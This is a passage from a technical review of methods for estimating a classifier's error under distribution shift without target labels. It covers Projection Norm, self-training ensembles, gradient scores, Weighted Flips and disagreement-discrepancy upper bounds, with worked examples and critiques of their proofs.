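Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, had already proved a similar result for classifiers. They studied knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Their student is linear, starts with all parameters at zero, and learns from the teacher's probabilities. If there are fewer examples than features, the student's parameters converge to the projection of the teacher's parameters onto the span of the examples. Otherwise, they converge to the teacher's parameters themselves.

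Both results require the labels to be numerical outputs. When applied to networks, Projection Norm uses only the predicted class as the label, so the projection only approximately describes the method.

By the second half of Phuong and Lampert's result, the retrained model equals the fitted one once the target sample contains as many linearly independent inputs as there are features. The score is then zero, whatever the loss. With a smaller sample, adding target inputs can only enlarge their span or leave it unchanged, so the linear score can only fall or stay the same. The score therefore depends on the size of the target sample as well as on the shift, and comparing two targets makes sense only with samples of the same size.

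### An experiment with features that confidence cannot see

Yu and colleagues tested the linear score on artificial data with 1,500 features. In the source, the first 1,000 features vary independently with variance 1, and the last 500 are always zero. In the target, the last 500 also vary, with variance $\sigma^2$. The class is the sign of the sum of the first and last features. They drew 500 training inputs and 500 target inputs, fitted a linear regression to the classes, and varied $\sigma$ from 0 to 10.

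The fitted model gives the last 500 features no weight because they were zero in training. Its outputs on the target therefore have the same distribution for every $\sigma$, and so does its confidence. The error still rises with $\sigma$, because the last feature has a growing influence on the true class. In the experiment the linear score rose with the error while confidence stayed flat. An approximate calculation from the same settings gives these values:

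| $\sigma$ | Error | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.80 |

The score rises because the new features make up a growing share of each target input, so retraining recovers less of what the fitted model learned from the old features.

But suppose the true class were the sign of the first feature alone. The training labels would not change, since the last feature is zero in training. The fitted model would therefore be the same, and so would the linear score at every $\sigma$, but the error would stay at 34%. The score responds to new variation in the target inputs whether or not the labels depend on it.

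The result also depends on the small sample. With 1,500 or more target inputs, the linear score would be zero for every $\sigma$ above zero, while the error would rise as before.

### The bound on the loss

Yu and colleagues go further and prove a bound that relates the test loss to the squared score. It uses the eigenvectors of $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$, which are perpendicular directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in the space of features. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the sum of the squared components of the target inputs along $v_j$, and the directions are in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The source has its own directions, defined in the same way from $X$. The proof relies on three assumptions:

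1. One true model produces all source and target labels without noise.
2. The true model has the same length after projection onto either span: $\lVert P\theta_\star\rVert_2=\lVert\tilde P\theta_\star\rVert_2$.
3. For some $k$, the $k$ strongest directions of the source span the same space as the $k$ strongest directions of the target, and the weaker source directions are perpendicular to the weaker target directions.

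Under these assumptions,

$$\frac{\lambda_m}{m}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{TestLoss}}{\mathrm{ProjNormLinear}^2}\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{k+1}}{m}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the shared directions cause no loss, because the model learned them in training. The other target directions are new to it, so the loss is

$$\mathrm{TestLoss}=\frac1m\sum_{j=k+1}^m\lambda_j\,\langle v_j,\theta_\star\rangle^2$$

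where $\langle v_j,\theta_\star\rangle$ is the component of the true model along $v_j$. Replacing every $\lambda_j$ with the largest or the smallest of them gives an upper and a lower bound, both proportional to the squared length of the true model along the directions found only in the target.

The squared score is a different length, that of the true model along the directions found only in the source. The model learned these directions, but retraining on the target cannot recover them. The equal-norm assumption makes the two lengths equal because the shared directions contribute the same amount to both projections.

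In the three-dimensional example, axis 1 is the shared direction, axis 2 occurs only in the source, and axis 3 occurs only in the target. With $k=1$, $m=2$ and $\lambda_2=s^2$, both bounds equal $s^2/2$, the exact ratio of the loss to the squared score.

### When the score and the loss separate

Small changes to the example break the link. The fitted model is $(1,1,0)$ in every row, and its length is $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41:

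| True model | Target inputs | Length of true model on target span | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0,s)$ | 1.41 | 1 | $s^2/2$ |
| $(1,1,3)$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0,s)$ | 3.16 | 1 | $9s^2/2$ |
| $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(2,0,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,s)$ | 1.73 | 0 | $s^2/3$ |

The score measures the part of the learned model that the target inputs don't use. In the first three rows that part is the parameter for axis 2, so the score is 1 whether the loss is large, small or zero. In the last row, the added input $(0,1,0)$ uses that parameter, so the score falls to 0, although the model still gets $(0,0,s)$ wrong. The loss depends on axis 3, and only the equal-norm assumption connects the score to the loss. That assumption fails in the last three rows.

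The third row shows a shift that makes the task easier. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that Projection Norm responds to such shifts as well as to harmful ones, and they found that it typically overpredicted error under label shift.

Shifts can also lower the loss in less artificial settings. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of fitted model with noisy labels. In their experiments on real images, blur lowered the loss of linear models below its value on the source data, and added noise raised it. Blur may help by removing fine detail, for which the model's parameters were poorly fitted. If so, the linear score could rise on blurred images because predictions on them no longer use those parameters, even as the loss falls.

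Mallinar and colleagues' theory also covers more sources of loss. They split the excess loss on the target into three parts, which come from any change in the true model, what the fitted model failed to learn, and the label noise it fitted. Yu and colleagues' assumptions remove the first and third parts. For the second, Mallinar and colleagues prove a lower bound in which each weak source direction contributes its target variance times the true model's squared coefficient in that direction. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the variance but not the coefficient.

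The score can miss a change in the loss even when all three assumptions hold. In the first row of the table, raising $s$ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the loss by 81 without changing the score. The bound allows for this because $\lambda_2=s^2$ also rises. Computing that eigenvalue requires only the unlabelled inputs, but Projection Norm uses one fitted line for all targets and doesn't correct for their eigenvalues.

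### Two details in the proof

The formal statement of the third assumption is too weak. It requires only that the space of weaker source directions and the space of weaker target directions have no vector in common except zero, although the text below it calls them orthogonal. Writing $P_\perp$ and $\tilde P_\perp$ for the projections onto these two spaces, the assumption as stated gives

$$\tilde P(I-P)=\tilde P_\perp-\tilde P_\perp P_\perp$$

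The proof drops the last term, which is zero only if the spaces are orthogonal. The later step that computes the squared score needs the same condition.

The bound can fail when two lines meet only at zero but cross at 60 degrees. In this counterexample, the training inputs are unchanged, the true model is $(1,1,-\sqrt3)$, and the target inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $s\,(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true model has length $\sqrt2$ on both spans, so the equal-norm assumption holds. The loss is $1.125s^2$ and the squared score is 0.75, so their ratio is $1.5s^2$, three times the supposed upper bound of $s^2/2$. The proposition is correct if it assumes orthogonality instead.

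The paper is also inconsistent about the scale of the eigenvalues. It first defines $\lambda_j$ as the eigenvalues of $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$, but the proposition calls them eigenvalues of $\tilde X^\top\tilde X/m$. The first definition is right, because using the second would divide by $m$ twice. In the original example, that would give a bound of $s^2/4$, half the true ratio. With 5,000 target inputs, the bound would be 5,000 times too small.

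### Checks on features from a real network

A network is not linear in its parameters, but close to its pretrained parameters $\theta_0$ it behaves approximately as if it were:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ measures how the output for image $x$ responds to a small change in each parameter. Using its entries as features, called neural tangent kernel features, turns fine-tuning into linear regression. Yu and colleagues computed these features for a random 500,000 of the 11 million parameters in a pretrained ResNet18. They checked the assumptions on 5,000 source images from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 images from each corrupted version.

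The third assumption held approximately. The strongest 200 or so directions of the source aligned well with those of the target, and later ones became closer to perpendicular. However, this comparison covered only the top 300 directions, and a set of 5,000 images can have up to 5,000.

The equal-norm assumption says that the true model has the same length on the two spans, and on most of the corrupted datasets the two lengths were within a factor of 2 of each other. But a factor of 2 can change the loss a lot. In the three-dimensional example, the true model $(1,1,\sqrt7)$ is exactly twice as long on the target span as on the source span, and its loss is seven times that of $(1,1,1)$ at the same score. The check also used the true labels of the corrupted images, which aren't available for a real unlabelled target.

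The first assumption probably rules out few cases in this setting. With 500,000 features and 10,000 images in all, some linear model can almost certainly fit any labels on both sets, even random ones. The result therefore depends mostly on the equal-norm assumption.

Yu and colleagues also used the linear score on these features to predict the error of the ordinary fine-tuned network. Across the corrupted CIFAR-10 datasets, $R^2$ was 0.914 and the rank correlation was 0.960. The fit was worse than full Projection Norm's for the same network but better than any older score's. This result is good evidence that the linear version captures much of what makes the full method work.

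The bound explains less of this fit than one might infer from the $R^2$. In Yu and colleagues' plot, the linear score runs only from about 10.5 to 11.1, while the error runs from about 10% to 80%. The squared score therefore grows by only about 12%, and a loss proportional to it would grow just as little. The eigenvalues of these features also fall roughly as a power of their rank, so $\lambda_{k+1}$ can be many times $\lambda_m$, and the bound allows a wide range of losses at any given score. Most of the rise in error must come from something that changes along with the score on these corruptions, such as the eigenvalues or the length of the true model on the target span. The theory gives no reason to expect the same relationship on other kinds of shift.

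## Other uses of pseudo-labels: self-training ensembles and gradient scores

Projection Norm trains a new network to reproduce the classifier's predictions on the target data, including its mistakes. A year earlier, *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) trained new networks to disagree with the classifier where it was probably wrong. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* later reduced the training to computing a single gradient.

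### How a self-training ensemble finds mistakes

Chen and colleagues' loop has four steps:

1. Train several networks on the labelled source data.
2. Let the networks vote on each target input, and list the inputs on which the majority differs from the classifier.
3. Give each listed input the majority's class as its pseudo-label.
4. Train the networks further on the source data and the listed inputs, then return to step 2 and draw up a new list.

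The estimated error is the share of target inputs on the final list. The pseudo-labels here come from the ensemble, so they always differ from the classifier's own predictions. Most experiments used five networks and five rounds.

The ensemble can reveal a classifier's mistake even when its own prediction is wrong. If a photograph shows something absent from the training data, the networks may predict different classes, and their majority vote may well differ from the classifier's prediction. Correct pseudo-labels also improve the ensemble's accuracy, because the networks are trained on them. When the source was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the target was MNIST-M, about 94% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and the ensemble's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.5% over three rounds.

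Chen and colleagues built the ensemble in two ways. One trains each network from different random initial weights. The other, representation matching, applies domain-adversarial training to a single network and uses copies saved along the way. These are accuracies for the second version:

| Source and target | True accuracy | Estimate before self-training | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MNIST-M | 27.2% | 33.1% | 27.5% |
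| MNIST, USPS | 67.6% | 70.3% | 68.2% |
| MNIST-M, USPS | 60.0% | 69.8% | 64.3% |
| Amazon product images, DSLR photographs | 76.3% | 80.5% | 78.1% |
| DSLR photographs, webcam images | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product images, webcam images | 73.0% | 74.3% | 70.6% |

Self-training lowered the accuracy estimate in all six cases. This removed most of the overestimate on MNIST-M, where the true error was highest, but made the last two estimates worse.

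### The conditions and the results

The analysis requires three things of the ensemble in every round. It must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right, it must mostly disagree with the classifier on the listed inputs, and on mistakes not yet listed it must be either right or divided. In the theoretical version, an input goes on the list when less than a share $\tau$ of the networks agree with the classifier. If the true accuracy is $A$, the estimate is then off by at most

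$$\max\Big\{\frac{\nu}{1-\tau}\,A,\;\varepsilon\,(1-A)\Big\}$$

Here $\nu$ is the networks' error rate where the classifier is right, and $\varepsilon$ limits the share of mistakes the loop misses. The theorem also requires $\tau>\sqrt{1-\tfrac34\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the chance that two networks disagree on an unlisted mistake that the ensemble doesn't confidently get right.

Chen and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the bound is loose at the values they measured. From MNIST to MNIST-M, $\nu$ was 3.2% and $\sigma^2$ was 26.5%, so the bound is at least 8 points, while the actual error was 0.3 points. From DSLR to webcam images, the values were 2.2% and 8.8%, so the bound is at least 62 points, while the actual error was 0.9 points. The theorem is therefore more useful as an explanation of how the loop can work than as a guarantee. Measuring $\nu$ and $\sigma^2$ also requires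 target labels, so the conditions are assumptions about the target. Garg and colleagues showed that every method needs assumptions of this kind.

Chen and colleagues tested 59 source-target pairs. ATC and Projection Norm did not exist yet, so the strongest baseline was Proxy Risk, which trains a second model to disagree with the classifier as much as possible across the whole target. The table gives MAEs in percentage points. Its last column gives the F1 score of the list of suspected mistakes, which combines the share of listed inputs that are mistakes with the share of mistakes that are listed. A perfect score is 1.

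| Target data | Average confidence | Proxy Risk | Ensemble, random weights | Ensemble, representation matching | F1, representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Office-31 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10-C, highest severity | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| iWildCam | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews, new product types | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.43 |

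The list of inputs is the method's main advantage over Projection Norm, which gives one number for a whole dataset. Engineers can label the listed inputs or send them to a person. Listing the least confident predictions instead gave an F1 of only 0.47 on the digits.

The error estimate can be accurate even when the list of suspected mistakes is not. When the list is as long as the number of mistakes, F1 equals the share of listed inputs that are mistakes. On the Amazon reviews, the estimates were within about 2 points on average but F1 was 0.43, so more than half of the listed reviews were probably classified correctly. The estimates were still close because the false alarms and missed mistakes cancelled out, as they do in ATC.

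On MNIST-M, the ensemble was right on 94% of the target data and the classifier on 27%, so an engineer would do better to replace the classifier than to estimate its error. On one iWildCam target, by contrast, the ensemble was less accurate than the classifier (39.7% versus 46.4%), yet the estimate was only 2.0 points off because the networks made different mistakes.

### When the ensemble shares the mistakes

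Mistakes that the ensemble shares with the classifier make the estimate too optimistic, as they do for raw disagreement. Suppose there are two classes, the ensemble is a single model, and that model and the classifier are each wrong on 40% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 36% of inputs and both are wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52% and the estimated accuracy is 8 points below the true accuracy of 60%. If they make identical mistakes, they agree on every input and the estimate is 40 points too high.

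Further rounds may not fix this. If every network labels foggy cats as dogs, as the classifier does, no foggy cat goes on the list and no pseudo-label corrects the mistake. The loop can recover only if the networks detect some related mistakes and training on the pseudo-labels for those inputs helps them recognise the rest.

Representation matching can also create false alarms. It makes target features resemble source features, which can match up the wrong classes if the class proportions have changed. Chen and colleagues say this is why random initial weights worked better on iWildCam. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires some knowledge of the target.

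### The gradient score

The gradient method, GdScore, trains no other networks. It runs the classifier on the target inputs and gives each one a label by this rule:

$$\tilde y=\begin{cases}\text{the predicted class}&\text{if confidence}>0.5\\ \text{a class drawn uniformly at random}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

It then computes the average cross-entropy loss $\ell$ on these labels and takes the gradient with respect to $W$, the weights of the classifier's last layer. The score is the size of that gradient:

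$$\mathrm{GdScore}=\Big\lVert\nabla_W\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell(x_i,\tilde y_i)\Big\rVert_r,\qquad \lVert v\rVert_r=\Big(\sum_j|v_j|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

The experiments used $r=0.3$. Computing the score needs no source data, but converting it into an error rate requires labelled shifted data, as with Projection Norm.

For a single input with last-layer features $z$, the gradient for the weights of class $k$ is $(p_k-\tilde y_k)\,z$, where $p_k$ is the softmax probability and $\tilde y_k$ is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. With two classes, this is the gradient of logistic regression. Suppose the classifier predicts class 1. The size of the gradient, as a multiple of the size of $z$, is:

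| Confidence in class 1 | Labelled with its own prediction | Labelled with the truth, prediction right | Labelled with the truth, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With true labels, a mistake made at 99% confidence has a gradient 99 times as large as a correct prediction at the same confidence. With the classifier's own label, both have a gradient of 0.01. Confident mistakes therefore barely change GdScore, a weakness it shares with the confidence methods. Two targets with the same features and outputs get the same score, apart from variation caused by the random labels, no matter how much the classifier's error differs between them.

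The random labels don't help with confident mistakes, because the rule applies only to unconfident predictions. With two classes it never applies, since confidence can't fall below 0.5. GdScore averages the gradients before measuring their size, so random labels don't necessarily enlarge the result. With ten classes, a prediction with 40% confidence that is labelled with its predicted class contributes a factor of $0.4-1=-0.6$ to the gradient for that class's weights. Random labels contribute $0.4-0.1=0.3$ on average, which is half the size and in the opposite direction.

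### The link to target loss

*Leveraging Gradients* motivates the score with a regression example in which the source data has slope $\theta_s$, the target has slope $\theta_t$, and the current model has slope $c$. With labels generated by the source rule, the gradient on the target is $(c-\theta_s)$ times the variance of the inputs. The paper rewrites $c-\theta_s$ as $(c-\theta_t)+(\theta_t-\theta_s)$ and interprets the first part as the distance from the best target model. But $\theta_t$ cancels out of the sum, so a model that has learned the source rule, with $c=\theta_s$, has zero gradient whatever the target rule is.

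The main theorem compares two settings of the last layer, $W$ and $W'$. For $r\ge1$ and $1/r+1/q=1$,

$$|L_T(W)-L_T(W')|\le\max\big\{\lVert\nabla L_T(W)\rVert_r,\lVert\nabla L_T(W')\rVert_r\big\}\,\lVert W-W'\rVert_q$$

This follows from the convexity of the loss in $W$. However, $L_T$ is the target loss with true labels, and GdScore is computed without those labels. The bound also limits the change in loss between two classifiers rather than the loss itself. The true gradient is zero if no other last layer has a lower target loss, even if the classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The theorem does not cover $r=0.3$. The paper gives a separate inequality for $r<1$, but its proof uses a rule that holds only for vectors without negative entries.

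### Which parts of the gradient score matter

The case for GdScore is therefore empirical. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the threshold for random labels hardly mattered, and $R^2$ for ResNet18 stayed between 0.959 and 0.972 for every threshold from 0 to 0.9. On Office-31, $R^2$ was 0.495 with no random labels, 0.667 at the chosen threshold of 0.5 and 0.131 at 0.9, although six pairs of domains are too few to measure the threshold's effect reliably. An engineer without labelled shifted data cannot find the best threshold.

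Pseudo-labels contribute less to GdScore than to Projection Norm. *Leveraging Gradients* also tested GradNorm, an earlier score that replaces the labels with equal probabilities for every class. With ResNet18, GradNorm had an $R^2$ of 0.951 on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.972 for GdScore) and 0.978 on CIFAR-100 (0.983 for GdScore). The gap was wider on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, where GradNorm had 0.894 and GdScore 0.971. Most of the information in GdScore apparently comes from the features and the outputs.

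The last layer's gradient was enough, giving an $R^2$ of 0.986 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.983 for the whole network's gradient. Training the network on the target data for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) before measuring the gradient made the score gradually worse.

### Does full retraining add anything?

GdScore takes much less compute than Projection Norm, which trains a whole network for hundreds of steps. *Leveraging Gradients* reports that GdScore was up to 80% faster on average over seven datasets with ResNet50, and about a hundred times faster on Office-31. Self-training ensembles also take more compute than a single gradient, since they train several networks and retrain them in every round.

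The decline with further training does not necessarily mean that retraining is wasted effort for Projection Norm, because that experiment measured gradients and Projection Norm measures how far the parameters move. Projection Norm also starts from the pretrained network, which has not learned the source task, so even confident labels change its parameters. Confident labels barely affect GdScore, which starts from the classifier that produced them.

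In the three-feature linear example, the fitted model reproduces its own outputs perfectly, so the gradient of the squared loss on them is zero for every target. But retraining from zero gave a Projection Norm score of 1.

Suppose an ensemble of linear models starts from random parameters and trains on the same source data. Each model learns 1 for the first two parameters but keeps its random initial value for the third, because the third feature is always zero in training. The models' outputs on the target input $(0,0,s)$ therefore differ, and the differences grow with $s$. Adding $(0,1,0)$ to the target lowers Projection Norm's score to 0 but leaves this disagreement unchanged. Neither method can recover the true third parameter, which determines the loss.

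So retraining uses information that a gradient at the classifier lacks, but that information may not correlate with the error. In *Leveraging Gradients*' own tests, GdScore usually had a higher $R^2$ than Projection Norm. The gradient may also be unnecessary for some tasks. On two BREEDS datasets with corrupted images, the nuclear norm, which uses only the softmax outputs, averaged an $R^2$ of about 0.98, compared with about 0.96 for GdScore. On Office-Home, GdScore did better, with 0.84 compared with 0.73 for the nuclear norm.

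### Later methods that adapt to the target

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, estimate accuracy from how a classifier's predictions change while it adapts to the target. Their method, Weighted Flips, trains the classifier for 1,000 steps to become more confident in its own predictions. It then finds which of the first 1,000 target inputs have changed predicted class and adds up their initial confidence percentiles. Inputs from an easy target should already form clear clusters, so few should switch. A curve fitted to labelled ImageNet data and corrupted images converts the total into an estimated accuracy, which is 76% for a total of 0 and 47% for a total of 100.

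Across 23 ImageNet-scale targets, Weighted Flips had an MAE of 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 for COT and 11.8 for ATC, neither of which had labelled shifted data. ATC was much better on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an MAE below 0.5 on each. On ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen to fool classifiers, Weighted Flips was off by 21.6 points and ATC by 20.5. Confident mistakes probably explain part of Weighted Flips' error there, because a very confident prediction contributes little to this kind of training and may never flip, even if it is wrong.

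*Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (2023) gets its pseudo-labels from a model adapted to the target without source data, and refines the estimate by perturbing the inputs. *AETTA* (2024) estimates the accuracy of a classifier as it adapts. It randomly switches off parts of the network, measures how often the predictions disagree, and corrects for predictions that favour a few classes.

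Some newer work relies less on pseudo-labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the class proportions of the training data as its reference instead of those of the detector's own predictions. Most of its estimates stayed within 10 points of the true error as the pseudo-labels drifted, and were less sensitive to the drift than average confidence was. *ODP-Bench*, by Yu and colleagues, leaves out methods that need additional training, so its collection of 1,444 trained models has not yet been used to test them.

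## The case for an upper bound instead of an estimate

Researchers usually grade error estimates by their average quality over many shifts. But someone who deploys a classifier faces a single shift, and Rosenfeld and Garg's main objection to most methods is that they give no indication of whether the estimate for that shift is accurate. The estimates also become more optimistic as the true error rises, so they are least reliable when a warning matters most. Rosenfeld and Garg instead calculate an upper bound on the error and state the condition under which it holds. This condition is still an assumption about the shift, but users can examine it before relying on the bound.

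### Disagreement discrepancy

The bound uses one new quantity, the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers. It is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

$$\Delta(f,h)=\Pr_{x\sim T}[f(x)\neq h(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim S}[f(x)\neq h(x)]$$

Let $y^*$ be the true labelling, the function that gives every input its correct class. Disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as making a mistake, so

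$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)=\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\Delta(f,y^*)$$

This equation is exact, but nobody can compute $\Delta(f,y^*)$ without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace the true labelling with a critic $h$, a second classifier that they train to agree with $f$ on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then

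$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\Delta(f,h)$$

Labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to estimate everything on the right.

The condition is plausible because training pushes the critic towards a labelling under which this classifier does badly, while the true labels don't depend on which classifier someone trains.

Older bounds were much looser. A 2010 bound by Ben-David and colleagues uses the largest change, from source to target data, in how often any two classifiers of a given kind disagree. If some pair disagrees on every target input and no source input, that change is 100 points and the bound rules out no error rate. Such a pair can exist even when the classifier under test works well. Requiring one of the two to be the classifier under test removes most of these irrelevant pairs and makes the search much easier.

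### Why the critic is linear

If the critic could be any function, it could agree with the classifier on every source input and disagree on every input found only in the target. For most shifts, the bound would then approach 100% and be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which compute a weighted sum for each class from either the network's last-layer features or its logits.

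The choice of a linear critic is based on earlier evidence that a linear function of a trained network's features can be accurate even after a large shift. If the true labelling were such a function, the best linear critic would by definition have at least as large a discrepancy. The bound still holds if the true labelling is more complicated, as long as the critic found by training has a discrepancy at least as large as the true labelling's.

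Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that this assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from sampling error, so Kirsch and Gal's charge of circularity against the disagreement theorem has some force here too. But one can reason about whether a simple critic could do worse than the true labeling function, and in at least one situation this reasoning correctly predicts when the bound will fail. It is much harder to predict when ATC's confident mistakes and unconfident correct predictions will balance.

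### The sampling term and a worked case

The bound so far refers to whole distributions, but in practice we have $n_S$ source examples and $n_T$ target inputs. The critic's discrepancy and the source error have to come from held-out examples, and chance can make either too low. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, gives a margin for this. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

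$$\mathrm{err}_T(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\hat\Delta(f,h)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}$$

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. The factor of 4 arises because a source example can move the total in either direction. It adds to the total if the classifier and the critic make the same mistake, and subtracts from it if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees. A target input can only add to the total.

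Suppose a classifier has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 40% of target inputs. The discrepancy is 37 points, so the bound is 45% before the sampling term. With 5,000 examples on each side and $\delta=0.01$, the term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{25{,}000\times4.605}{2\times5{,}000\times5{,}000}}\approx0.048$$

The error should therefore be at most 49.8%. With only 500 examples on each side, the sampling term would be 15.2 points and the bound would be 60.2%.

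The 1% chance of failure covers only unlucky samples. It does not include the chance that the assumption about the critic is false.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on the same eleven image datasets as the confidence estimates: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, four BREEDS datasets, satellite images and tissue slides from WILDS, and three collections that mix photographs with drawings or computer-generated images. They trained some networks on source data alone and others with methods that also learn from unlabelled target inputs. These methods include FixMatch, which trains on confident pseudo-labels, and BN-adapt, which adjusts a network's internal normalization to the target.

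The table shows results without domain-adversarial training. The rows with a margin show the versions of ATC and COT that add a fixed number of points, here aiming to make 95% of estimates safe.

| Method | MAE (points) | Estimated error at least as high as true error | Average gap when accuracy was overestimated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% of shifts | 8.4 |
| ATC with a margin | 15.0 | 94.4% | 8.8 |
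| COT with a margin | 14.0 | 94.4% | 6.5 |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Bound, critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

The percentages correspond to 90 combinations of target and training method, so the bound from logits failed once, by a tenth of a point. The June 2023 version of the paper compares the bound only with confidence methods, so it doesn't show how agreement-on-the-line would have performed on the same shifts.

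### The price in looseness

Users accept a much less precise number in exchange for this reliability. If a classifier's true error is 20%, the bound is typically about 35% with a critic that uses logits, and would be about 48% with one that uses features. Logits give a tighter bound because there is only one per class, compared with hundreds or thousands of features, and a critic with fewer inputs has fewer ways to disagree with the classifier.

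Much of the gap comes from the sampling term. Some BREEDS targets had as few as 68 examples, and for those the term alone adds at least 18 points. Without it, the MAE falls to 8.3, which is not far above ATC's. The result is still safe two and a half times as often as ATC's estimate.

Without the sampling term, the result was too optimistic on 22 of the 90 shifts, by 7.2 points on average, which raises a doubt about the assumption. Small samples could explain many of these failures, since just over a fifth of the shifts had fewer than 500 target examples. But with 5,000 examples on each side, chance would typically move the result by only about a point, so a 7-point failure would mean that the critic's discrepancy was too small. In such cases the sampling term may hide a failed assumption. If so, the bound could fail more often on large datasets, where the term is small.

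Estimates with a fixed margin are competitive with the bound. ATC with a margin had the same MAE as the bound from logits and was safe on 85 shifts, compared with 89 for the bound. COT with a margin had a slightly lower MAE than the bound. The bound's clearer advantage is that its failures are smaller. When ATC with a margin failed, it overestimated accuracy by 8.8 points. Choosing a margin also requires labelled data from other shifts, which the bound does not need.

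### When the assumption fails

Domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, should make the bound less reliable. When a critic has a large discrepancy, guessing "target" whenever it disagrees with the classifier is one way to tell source from target. In the worked case, this rule is right on 40% of target inputs and 97% of source inputs, an average of 68.5%. Training that prevents such rules from working also prevents any critic from having a large discrepancy, even if the classifier is wrong on most target inputs.

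The test results matched this prediction. With domain-adversarial training, the bound from logits held on only 75% of shifts and overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average when it failed. ATC avoided overestimating accuracy on 18% of these shifts, and its overestimates averaged 10.0 points. The bound from features still held on every shift, with an MAE of 19.2 points.

Once someone has labelled the target data, they can sometimes confirm that the assumption held. They can do this when the measured error is so far below the bound that sampling error cannot explain the difference. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this check to shifts with at least 500 target examples and no domain-adversarial training, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation. It confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of these shifts using features and 25.7% using logits. The check left the rest undecided, so the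 support for the assumption is weaker than the 98.9% success rate might suggest.

They also looked for a warning sign that needs no labels. As they restricted the critic to fewer combinations of features, the bound got lower and eventually failed on many shifts. Around the same point, the critic began to learn more slowly and erratically. Their validity score divides the critic's highest agreement with the classifier on the source by the sum of its starting agreement and the size of every change, up or down, on the way there. If agreement rises from 90% to 95% to 97%, the score is 1. If it goes from 90% to 80% to 97%, the score is $0.97/(0.90+0.10+0.17)=0.83$. Higher scores roughly corresponded to looser, safer bounds. The score was the first measure they tried, and it comes with no guarantee.

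### ODD: less disagreement where the data overlap

*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) changes how the critic is trained in order to tighten the bound. If an input is common in both source and target, the original training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the classifier on it. Because the classifier has already learned from labelled examples of such inputs, the resulting critic can disagree with it more than the true labels plausibly would.

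ODD (overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy) first trains a small network to predict whether an input comes from the source or the target. It then multiplies the disagreement loss on each target input by the predicted probability that the input comes from the target. An input found only in the target keeps its weight of 1, and one equally common in both gets about 0.5. The bound's formula stays almost the same, but the critic is less pessimistic.

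Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier image tests and reran the original bound for comparison. These are the results without domain-adversarial training:

| Bound | MAE (points) | Share of shifts on which it held |
|---|---|---|
| Original, features | 28.4 | 100% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 | 98.9% |
| Original, logits | 15.3 | 98.9% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 | 93.4% |

They also trained a classifier to detect toxic online comments, using comments that don't mention Black people, and tested it on comments that do. Its accuracy fell from about 75% to 65%. The original bound guaranteed an accuracy of about 58%, and ODD raised that to 63%.

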